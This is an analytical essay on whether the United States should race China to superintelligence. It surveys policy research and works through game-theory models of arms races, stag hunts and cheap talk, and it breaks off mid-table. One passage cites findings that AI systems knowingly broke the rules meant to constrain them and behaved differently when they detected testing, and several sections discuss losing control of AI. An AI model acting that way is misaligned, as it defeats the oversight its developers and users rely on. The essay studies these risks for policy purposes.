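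NIPP takes the opposite view, that China favours arms control on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. It expects that American courts would enforce the rules at home, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody followed them in China. If that is true, a treaty without strong inspections would be a trap, but it would not be one if the Chinese government were itself afraid of what it might build.

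Sheehan thinks a binding treaty is unrealistic for now because the two countries' security establishments distrust each other too deeply. He suggests "safety in parallel", in which each country regulates AI for its own reasons and shares what it learns about controlling the technology. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises. But the idea depends on China worrying about the risks for its own reasons, and finding out whether it does is the kind of work specialists do.

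A secret American AGI project would most provoke a government that expected to lose everything if the project succeeded. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, considers the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. A government that believed this and found out about the project would have strong reasons to sabotage it. One that thought AGI was a fantasy might ignore it for years. A government close behind in the race would try to steal the results. Sullivan and Feldman warn that a single national champion adds little security if others can quickly copy what it builds.

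None of the four policies is best against all four governments. Some other measures are useful almost regardless of what China wants, and Sullivan and Feldman count computing power, basic research, talent, energy and alliances among them. They advise officials to plan for the world they think most likely, check how each policy would perform in the others, and ask which policies they could reverse. Knowing Beijing's aims is therefore most valuable before steps that are hard to reverse, such as a secret crash programme or a long unilateral pause.

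### Whether specialists assume a benign China

Ben Millwood asked for this kind of knowledge early on in *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk discuss strategy. He worried that Aschenbrenner had modelled China crudely on the Soviet Union, or even on American expansionism. His own impression was that Beijing cares mainly about its national security and about territory it regards as Chinese, including Taiwan, and wants global dominance only as far as it needs it for protection. If so, Beijing might be more open to the argument that AGI is too dangerous to build. Millwood admitted that he was no expert and had so far read only summaries of Aschenbrenner's argument, and he asked people who knew more to step in.

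Several readers agreed with him, including one who had spent a decade in China and often saw people confidently repeat inaccurate claims about it. Others disagreed, including one who also claimed no expertise but had become more hawkish after reading a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report judged AI catastrophes especially likely to start in China, because the government pushes hard for breakthroughs, handles crises badly and censors news of accidents. It added that countries slightly behind in a technological race tend to take the greatest risks to catch up.

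Another exchange was about whether talk of a race is itself harmful. One commenter wanted people who did not understand China to stop loudly predicting that a race was the only way. A second replied that people who believe this should say so openly, because others can then argue with them and because hidden intentions to race cause much of the trouble. The first commenter conceded that the rule had been too broad. Someone also suggested that Chinese policy-making may be too opaque for anyone outside senior government to understand. If so, even good specialists would be limited in what they could offer.

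These replies raise a fair objection, which is that people who call for a better understanding of China often seem to expect it to be reassuring. Millwood's guess about Beijing's aims was fairly mild, and Triolo's proposals mostly involve more cooperation. But close study of China has led other specialists to favour harder competition:

- Williams (2025) thinks that Xi is determined to outpace the United States in AI, and that China's approach may fail if America and its allies cut off the flow of technology. This is an argument for denying technology to China because of how its system works.
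- Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, reads Communist Party sources as evidence that Beijing takes AGI seriously and sees it partly as a lever of international power.
- Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, criticises the Trump administration for relaxing chip controls, and warns that it may be giving up a long-term advantage for short-term stability.

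An analyst with a less hawkish view of Beijing's aims can still give tough advice. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, concludes that AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley's, and might never be. Stokes still wants the United States to keep its technology out of Chinese AI development, to rehearse when and how it might stop China from building AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with Beijing. His advice is meant to guard against a change in Chinese priorities, and a reader could accept his account of China today but reject the advice.

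Knowing what China is trying to build can also change how the United States should race. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese effort to reach AGI partly through robots, drones and vehicles that learn from the physical world. In comments published by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where he works, William Hannas says that spending billions more on data centres is not enough and that the United States needs competing approaches. An American government that assumed China was building the same thing as Silicon Valley might focus on larger language models and fall behind in the approach that turned out to matter.

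The charge of optimism is a fair warning about particular specialists, but it does not refute the specialists' view that the right strategy depends on Beijing's aims. Hawks who want to race because of what they have learned about Xi's plans share that view. But specialists do sometimes overstate their case. The newsletter ChinaTalk has said that the whole race narrative depends on the assumption that China is also sprinting toward AGI. Aschenbrenner's version does not, because he expected the Chinese sprint to start later. To answer him, a specialist has to say what Beijing would do at that point.

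## The case against racing that does not depend on Beijing's aims

AGI has not yet looked close, and specialists may never agree on what Beijing would do if it did. Some opponents of racing think they can make their case without settling that question. They believe a race to superintelligence would go badly for the United States whatever the Chinese government wanted.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a detailed case of this kind. They grant advocates of racing two premises without defending either: that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who accepts both premises should want to avoid a race.

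### How a decisive advantage becomes a reason for restraint

The first argument against racing is that it could lead to war. Superintelligence could give a country a decisive advantage only if it overcame nuclear deterrence, so a government that was losing the race would have a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival built it. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited.

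Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war with China, and they reject all of them. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no rival to beat. The project might stay secret, but its power use, buildings and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might not attack because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States would not have a big enough lead to take time for safety work.

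Better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies could steal the research, China would keep pace, and if they could not, an attack might look like the only way left to stop the project.

The next danger is that the builders lose control of their AI system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI could give a country a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it. To be decisive, it would have to be far ahead of every other AI system, which probably means that its abilities had improved very quickly. Methods of control that worked on weaker systems might then fail, and engineers would have little time to find new ones. A race would shorten that time and draw money and researchers away from research on control.

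Even a controlled superintelligence could damage the country that won the race. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, could overpower other Americans as easily as foreigners, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. A race would also push the government to build the system quickly and in secret, with no public say in how it was used, which could weaken the liberal democracy that advocates of racing want to protect from China.

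Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government would rather see both sides hold back than race alone. That makes the contest a stag hunt.

### Where the argument is weakest

The list of ways to avoid war leaves out deterrence. China might understand superintelligence and know it is losing the race, yet not attack because it fears American retaliation. Katzke and Futerman answer that retaliation for a limited strike would be uncertain. Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out such a strike. He argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike, because progress in AI has no obvious threshold.

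Mazarr's reasons also weaken the case for racing. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would offer a chance of absolute dominance. If he is right, a preventive war is less likely, but winning the race is also worth less. Katzke and Futerman can accept this, because they are arguing only with people who believe that winning would bring dominance.

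The danger of war also depends on what Beijing believes, which is one of the four meanings of "intentions". For that danger to arise, according to IAPS, China would have to expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to remove the Communist Party from power or end China's status as a great power. Beijing would have less to fear if Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones. The wide American lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety's sake is therefore also the most likely to provoke an attack.

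American decisions could depend on similar beliefs. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about the arrival of AGI. Participants' views of what the first country to develop it would gain affected how seriously they considered options that could undermine stability in a crisis.

The danger to democracy gives American citizens a reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter the kind of government the argument assumes, one that cares only about surviving among rivals. Such a government loses little when power at home becomes more concentrated, and the officials who decide to race might expect to hold that power themselves.

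### How dangerous a race would have to be

Even in a stag hunt, a government needs some confidence in its rival. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with numbers. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table prints the last two payoffs the wrong way round if the row player's payoff comes first, as it usually does. Read that way, restraint would be best whatever the rival did.)

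If *q* is the chance that China holds back, American restraint is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 1 + *q*. Restraint is therefore better whenever *q* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

But someone who believes in decisive advantage would rate holding back alone far below 0. If it were worth −100 and the other numbers stayed the same, Washington would have to be about 93 percent sure of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race would itself be nearly as bad as losing. If a mutual race were worth −90, the required confidence would fall to about 56 percent, which two governments that distrust each other would still find hard to reach.

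They also give an example in which a government that puts security first would build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice for the American state, though perhaps not for humanity.

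The example's result is easy to reverse. If building also carried a 15 percent chance of a catastrophic war, its total risk would rise to 23.5 percent and stopping would be safer. Stopping would also be safer if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent. The first change concerns the danger of racing, but the second concerns what China would do and so depends on Beijing's aims.

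The case against racing is entirely independent of Beijing's aims only if winning is as bad as losing. If nobody could control a superintelligence, whoever built it would destroy everyone. The United States would then lose nothing by holding back against a rival committed to racing, since it would be doomed either way, and it might save itself by holding back against any other kind of rival. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold roughly this view of the technology in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

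Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be bad, but not as bad as extinction, could also favour restraint against a committed racer, but only if the danger from racing were very high. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 and Chinese dominance as a loss of 50, and that China, working alone and unhurried, would have a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. The expected loss from holding back would be 55. If the United States were sure to win any race that did not end in extinction, racing would be better unless it carried more than a 55 percent chance of extinction. If the United States had only an even chance of winning, the threshold would still be 40 percent. Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent could therefore accept this reasoning and still favour racing.

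Even shared fear of the technology may not stop a race. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region", in which both governments know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. A RAND game theory study found that a prisoner's dilemma could arise, but that the governments might be able to cooperate if both judged the risks to be greater than the benefits of coming first.

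### The evidence for a high level of danger

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, try to show that the danger is high enough. They name three risks: that the United States loses the race, that the race leads to war, and that humanity loses control of AI. They are less certain about the risk of war than Katzke and Futerman are. They write that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

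War could also start without a deliberate attempt to stop a rival's project. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but AI is much harder to measure, so each side might enter a crisis believing it was the stronger. A state that was losing ground in a race might also let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions.

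As evidence that people could lose control of AI, Rendall and colleagues cite investigations in 2026 of AI systems that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. They add that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently when they can. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These findings make the danger hard to dismiss, but they do not show that a race would probably end in catastrophe. The survey question covered power-seeking AI of any strength, including systems that people might still be able to stop, and Rendall and colleagues say that none of their scenarios is inevitable.

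Rendall and colleagues are more persuasive when they turn to Aschenbrenner's plan in Situational Awareness, which is to win by a wide margin and use part of the lead to work on safety. The plan depends on three conditions, all of which could fail even if the engineers succeeded. China must not attack before the United States succeeds, Washington must then be able to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable losses, and the American government must want to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so.

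Part of their case still depends on what China is doing. They argue that Beijing does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that talk of a race could push it into one. If China were already racing in secret, it would be too late for the United States to avoid provoking a race, and they would have to argue from the danger of the technology alone.

### Policies that do not require a guess about Beijing

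If a race is dangerous and China's aims are uncertain, one response is to look for measures that would help whatever those aims are. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible afterwards.

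Much of this strategy would be useful whatever China intends. Tougher infrastructure would limit the damage a secret racer could do, and it would make sabotage less tempting to a government that feared an American lead. A government with no interest in AGI would have little reason to object. But the strategy relies on a guess about technology instead of one about China, because no country could withstand a sudden leap that disarmed it before its defences could adapt. It also does nothing to slow AI development, so it is unlikely to satisfy people whose main fear is loss of control.

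Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is similar but would require more of both governments. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare American society for disruption by protecting infrastructure and strengthening cybersecurity. Mazarr rejects keeping the peace through mutual threats of sabotage. He argues that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate, and that permanent threats to strike first would have undermined it.

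The promises could be made without being meant, and Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for them to solve the problem alone. Beijing could also see continued investment as racing. Mazarr is somewhat reassured by reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. Knowledge of Chinese beliefs therefore matters even here, though his plan would lose less than most if those reports were wrong.

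*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a related case to people who do want to compete. It argues that resilience and risk management should be at the core of a competitive national AI strategy.

Research on keeping AI under control may be the easiest measure to defend, since no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues therefore think the United States should share what it learns, even without an agreement. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States did not have to trust the Soviet government to benefit from safer Soviet weapons.

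### Whether American companies created the race story

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, say that the AI race with China "isn't a race and isn't worth running". The race might not be worth running even if Beijing were racing as hard as it could. The claim that there is no race is partly about what China is doing, and critics who make it often add that American companies have promoted the idea of a race because it serves their interests.

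The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports to Congress. In November 2024, its top recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending an American race. He also found basic errors, including several references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a "closed model". One reader objected that such mistakes do not matter much if AGI is close, and that the 2017 Chinese plan Lovely discussed reveals little about what Beijing privately wants now. Lovely replied that he had also cited more recent sources,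 and that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing.

This criticism of Helberg is convincing, because he made a factual claim about China that the report did not support. It is weaker as evidence about China, because the commission may not have looked very hard for evidence. A defender of the recommendation could also fall back on the structural view, which does not depend on proof that China has already started racing.

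The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in his 2026 chapter *The most dangerous fiction*. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three co-authors followed it with *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper on the part that technology companies and investors have played. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based largely on that paper, gives many examples:

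- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. The New Yorker reported that one official later concluded it was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
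- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and cited the need to beat China in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

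These cases show that companies have used the race to ask for money and lighter regulation, but not that they invented it. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That plan stated a real ambition, although leading the world in AI is different from racing to superintelligence.

American companies also want different things. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies invoke competition with China. Washington has not consistently acted as though it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

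The evidence for the industry's influence also comes from sources that are not independent of one another. Transformer's editor and the writer of its article both worked on *When the chips are down*, and Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for the same claim. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. That foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, funded two of the research organisations that the article says shaped the Biden administration's policy on China.

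A story can serve someone's interests and still be true. An arms maker gains when its country has enemies, but the enemies may be real. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund after publishing his essay, and Transformer reports that it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He may have written the essay to attract investors, but someone who sincerely believed his forecast would have made the same investments. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere, and people without an AI company to promote, such as Ferguson, also believe in the race. The companies' interests are a reason to check what they say about China, which requires evidence from China.

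According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a 2026 essay collection from Cambridge University warn that talk of an arms race could be self-fulfilling. But that warning assumes that China would race only if it thought others were racing, so these critics are also making a claim about Beijing's intentions.

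## When uncertainty alone is enough to cause a race

Two conditional racers that knew each other's preferences could both hold back. The structural view is right only if uncertainty about those preferences would make them race anyway. How much uncertainty that takes is partly a mathematical question. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) finds conditions under which a tiny chance of facing a committed racer makes two governments certain to arm, even though both almost certainly prefer that neither does. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a simpler version that is easy to work through by hand. Both papers are about conflict in general, but "arming" can stand for racing to advanced AI.

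### The fear spiral

Two governments choose once, at the same moment, whether to arm. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one arms, it gains *m*, the value of being ahead, and its rival loses *d*, which is larger than *m*. Arming has a cost, which may be money, political trouble or a leader's own reluctance. Each government knows its own cost, but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, *C*.

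| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Government arms** | −cost | *m* − cost |
| **Government does not arm** | −*d* | 0 |

A government whose cost of arming is below *m* is a committed racer, because it prefers to arm even if its rival doesn't. If its cost is between *m* and *d*, it is a conditional racer, which prefers to arm only if its rival does. If its cost is above *d*, it is a committed abstainer, because it would rather fall behind than arm.

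Suppose the rival arms whenever its cost is below some cutoff *x*, which happens with probability *x*/*C*. A government then gets *m*(1 − *x*/*C*) minus its own cost if it arms, and −*d*(*x*/*C*) if it doesn't. Arming is therefore better whenever the government's cost is below *m* + (*x*/*C*)(*d* − *m*), which becomes 1 + (*x*/*C*)(*d* − 1) if *m* is 1.

Let *d* be 10 and *C* be 9. One government in nine, or 11 percent, is a committed racer, with a cost below 1. If only those governments armed, *x* would be 1 and the rule would give a new cutoff of 2. Governments with costs between 1 and 2 would prefer that nobody armed, but an 11 percent chance of meeting a committed racer is enough to make them arm. Their rivals can work this out and now have more governments to fear, so the cutoff rises to 3. It keeps rising by 1 until it reaches 9 and every government arms. A government with a cost of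 8 ends up with −8, although it and almost any rival could both have had 0 if neither had armed.

If *C* is 12 instead, the cutoff starts at 1 again but rises more slowly, to 1.75, 2.31 and 2.73, and never passes 4, so a third of governments arm. If *C* is 20, the cutoff stops at 1.82 and only 9 percent arm.

| Highest possible cost (*C*) | Committed racers | Committed abstainers | Final cutoff | Governments that arm |
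|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11% | none | 9 | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 17% | 4 | 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% | 1.82 | 9% |

### What stops the spiral

The outcome differs between the first two cases mainly because the second allows for committed abstainers, which will not arm however frightened they are. This limits how likely a rival is to arm, so some conditional racers are better off waiting. The share of committed racers also falls, but only from 11 to 8 percent, which is too small a change to explain the difference in outcome. With these numbers, the share of governments that arms is 1/(*C* − 9) once *C* is at least 10. All of them arm when *C* is 10, but only half do when it is 11, even though just 9 percent are then abstainers.

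Making committed racers rarer does not help in the same way. If *C* is 9 and *m* is only 0.01, about one government in 900 is a committed racer, but the cutoff still rises to 9. Getting there takes about 45 steps of "they will fear that we will fear", and real leaders may not reason that far. If they stopped after a few steps, most of them would hold back.

The outcome therefore depends on what kinds of rival each government thinks possible, and beliefs about AI directly affect this. A decisive strategic advantage would make *d* very large. If *d* were 20 in the second case, no government's cost could exceed it, so there would be no abstainers and everyone would arm. Fear of losing control of AI has the opposite effect because it raises the cost of racing. A government that agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence would be a committed abstainer. If Washington and Beijing each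 thought the other might hold that view, the spiral could stop even if neither did.

A race can sometimes be avoided even without abstainers. Baliga and Sjöström showed that when *m* is very small and there are no abstainers, everyone is bound to arm only if low costs are common enough, which means that for every cost *c* up to the maximum, the share of governments with costs below *c* must be at least *c*/*d*. An even spread of costs from 0 to 9 meets this condition. But suppose that 5 percent of governments are committed racers and all the others have a cost of about 5. One of the others would arm as a precaution against the committed racers only if its cost were below 1.45, so it can hold back if it expects others like it to do the same. They might still all arm, but only if they expected each other to. In an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, states were either greedy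 or security-seeking, and a few greedy states did not frighten the rest into arming either.

So the spiral requires both a small chance that the rival is aggressive and a range of intermediate types it might be, each a little more willing to arm than the next. Someone who believes Beijing is either bent on domination or strongly opposed to a race is uncertain about its aims, but this kind of uncertainty may not cause a race.

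Public knowledge of just one government's aims is enough to stop mutual fear from causing a race. Suppose that *C* is 9, as in the first case, and that both sides know the American cost is 2 or more. The United States can then hold back despite an 11 percent chance that China is a committed racer. If China is a conditional racer, it can hold back too, because it need not fear that the United States is secretly aggressive. The United States could therefore make restraint possible by revealing its own aims, without learning anything about China's.

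Secret knowledge is much less useful. Suppose American spies discover that China's cost is 8, so that it would much prefer mutual restraint, but Beijing does not know that they know. Beijing still expects the United States to arm, so it arms, and the United States has to arm as well. This is a problem for the specialists' view, because even if the United States correctly judged China to be a conditional racer, the best American strategy might not change unless Beijing also had reason to expect American restraint.

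### How cheap talk could help

Conditional racers can't avoid a race just by telling each other what they are, because a committed racer would also claim to be peaceful. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself. Such claims are cheap talk, meaning that any government can make them freely and none is bound by them. Baliga and Sjöström found that cheap talk can still prevent most races, though it takes more than a simple exchange of peaceful promises.

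In their solution, governments fall into three groups by cost. The "very tough" group has the lowest costs and includes every committed racer, the "fairly tough" group comes next, and the large "peaceable" group has the highest costs. Each government announces either "Hawk" or "Dove" before it decides whether to arm. Very tough and peaceable governments say "Dove", and fairly tough ones say "Hawk". They then act as follows:

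- If both say "Hawk", neither arms, because both have shown that they are not committed racers.
- If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm.
- If both say "Dove", peaceable governments hold back and very tough ones arm.

A fairly tough government cares most about matching its rival, so it says "Hawk" to be certain of what the rival will do. A very tough government says "Dove" because it hopes a peaceable rival will stay unarmed. Peaceable governments know they may meet one of these liars, but they accept the risk if liars are rare.

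The spiral stops because the fairly tough governments have identified themselves. A peaceable government that hears "Dove" no longer has to worry about rivals only slightly tougher than itself, and fear had spread through those rivals. The talk never reveals which governments are committed to racing.

The table below gives the solution to their equations when *C* is 9 and *d* is 10. At these values, every government would arm if they did not talk to each other.

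| Gain from arming alone (*m*) | Committed racers | Chance that both hold back after talking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | no solution of this kind |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 82% |
| 0.001 | 0.011% | 93% |

Talk can therefore nearly end the race, but only when committed racers are very rare. Even then it might fail, because governments could ignore each other's messages. The equations also have a second solution in which, as *m* gets very small, both sides hold back only about half the time.

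Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of all three kinds of talk. In 1912 Britain sincerely sought to avoid a naval race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but the Germans took a hard line and the race went ahead. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement, which he did not intend to respect, limiting his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. These cases fit the three groups, but historians can sort the leaders because they know what happened next, which Churchill's contemporaries did not. Nobody has agreed, either, on what "Hawk" would mean in talks about AI.

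The result also depends on each side gaining little by arming when the other does not. Baliga and Sjöström note that talking first is useless if both sides know they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who believes in decisive strategic advantage thinks racing alone would bring an enormous gain, at least if the winner could control its AI. That person should expect committed racers to be common and Chinese assurances to be worth little. Someone who expects a lead to be modest or brief has more reason to value talks, even if they produce no treaty.

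People outside government can make a race more likely by what they say in public. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, an extremist wants his own government to arm and knows what arming would cost it, which the foreign government does not know. He makes a public provocation only when his government is a conditional racer that would otherwise hold back. The provocation makes the foreign government more likely to arm, so his own government arms too. This happens even though everyone knows what he wants, because each government has to take into account a message that the other may act on. An American company that wanted a race could have the same effect if it understood the US government better than the Chinese government did. Its warnings could still lead to a race even if both governments knew about its financial motive.

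### Models in which both sides know the stakes

A better-known model of the race leaves out uncertainty about the rival's aims. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *r*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *k*, which represents the danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

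Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *r*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this increase is more than *k* and in a stag hunt if it is less.

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *r* is 20 percent. Accelerating alone then raises the expected prize by 2.4. The American payoffs are as follows, first with a danger of 1 and then with a danger of 3:

| | China at baseline | China accelerates |
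|---|---|---|
| **US at baseline, danger 1** | 6 | 2.6 |
| **US accelerates, danger 1** | 7.4 | 5 |
| **US at baseline, danger 3** | 6 | 0.6 |
| **US accelerates, danger 3** | 5.4 | 3 |

With the smaller danger, accelerating is better whatever China does. With the larger one, it is better only if China accelerates.

In this model, acceleration is always the best reply to acceleration because the first country to accelerate is assumed to cause all the danger and the second to add none. If the second country added further danger worth more than 2.4, the United States would do better to stay at the baseline pace even if China accelerated. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change.

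In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose each round until one of them reaches AGI, and earn smaller returns from AI along the way. Each can then hold back for as long as the other does, and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. Suppose the danger is 1, and each country earns 1 per round if both hold back, 0.8 if both accelerate, and 1.2 if it accelerates alone. Restraint can last if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. It breaks down if the chance is 50 percent, because there may be no later round in which to punish a country for accelerating. The threat also works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

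Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. In the model, repeated play, AI "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

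China's intentions may still matter. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the prizes and dangers the same way, and they list both assumptions as limitations. Neither government in their model has anything to learn about what the other wants, so the model cannot be used to test whether such knowledge would help. It does show that the most important thing to know would be whether Beijing thinks the gain from accelerating is larger than the danger. If a prisoner's dilemma appears, it is because the modellers settled that question in advance through the numbers they chose.

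### The reply that the race is a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, objects to the habit of assuming those numbers. Katzke and Futerman had already called the race a trust dilemma, and Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) had argued that going fast is not clearly good for a country even if it considers only its own interests. The essay adds a simple test of how dangerous AI must be for the race to stop being a prisoner's dilemma.

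Winning the race with an AI that the winner can control is worth *W*, and losing to such an AI is equally bad, at −*W*. There is a probability *p* that the winner loses control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe worth −*D* to each side. If nobody builds superintelligence, both get 0. A country that builds it alone has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so if its rival holds back, it should hold back too when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The game is a stag hunt above the threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it.

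The essay was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that deterrence cannot keep AI in check as it does nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but in Ash's view building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that kept its promise not to build one would then be unable to retaliate against a country that cheated. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

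The reply is right that a much smaller chance of catastrophe can turn the game into a stag hunt. How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the threshold, because a country can't lose if its rival holds back. But Ash's worry applies again when a country is unsure that its rival will hold back. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, which is exactly the threshold, holding back is as good as racing only if the United States is certain that China will hold back too. At 20 percent, the United States would need to be more than 44 percent confident, or about 71 percent if losing were five times as bad as winning is good. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part of an agreement.

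The essay's evidence that decision-makers take the danger seriously enough comes mainly from the heads of Western AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it is "not zero". The essay notes that Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control, but also that a layperson can't easily tell what he meant. But the race is between governments, and each acts on its own estimate of the danger. If Washington put it at 20 percent and Beijing at 5 percent, and both thought catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, Washington would be a conditional racer and Beijing a committed one. Turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt therefore requires both governments, not just the American one, to take the danger seriously enough.

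Leaders may also disagree about how much winning is worth. One reader pointed out that a ruler who expected superintelligence to save him from ageing and death might value winning far more than the essay assumes. The essay's writer replied that government leaders do not take such things into account, though the heads of AI companies might.

Even with identical beliefs, two governments may choose differently because one is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a contest in which a country can either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause for maximum safety. When the winner takes everything and the two countries are equally capable, one set of their assumptions gives these results:

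| Cost of catastrophe, if a safe win is worth 1 | What each country does |
|---|---|
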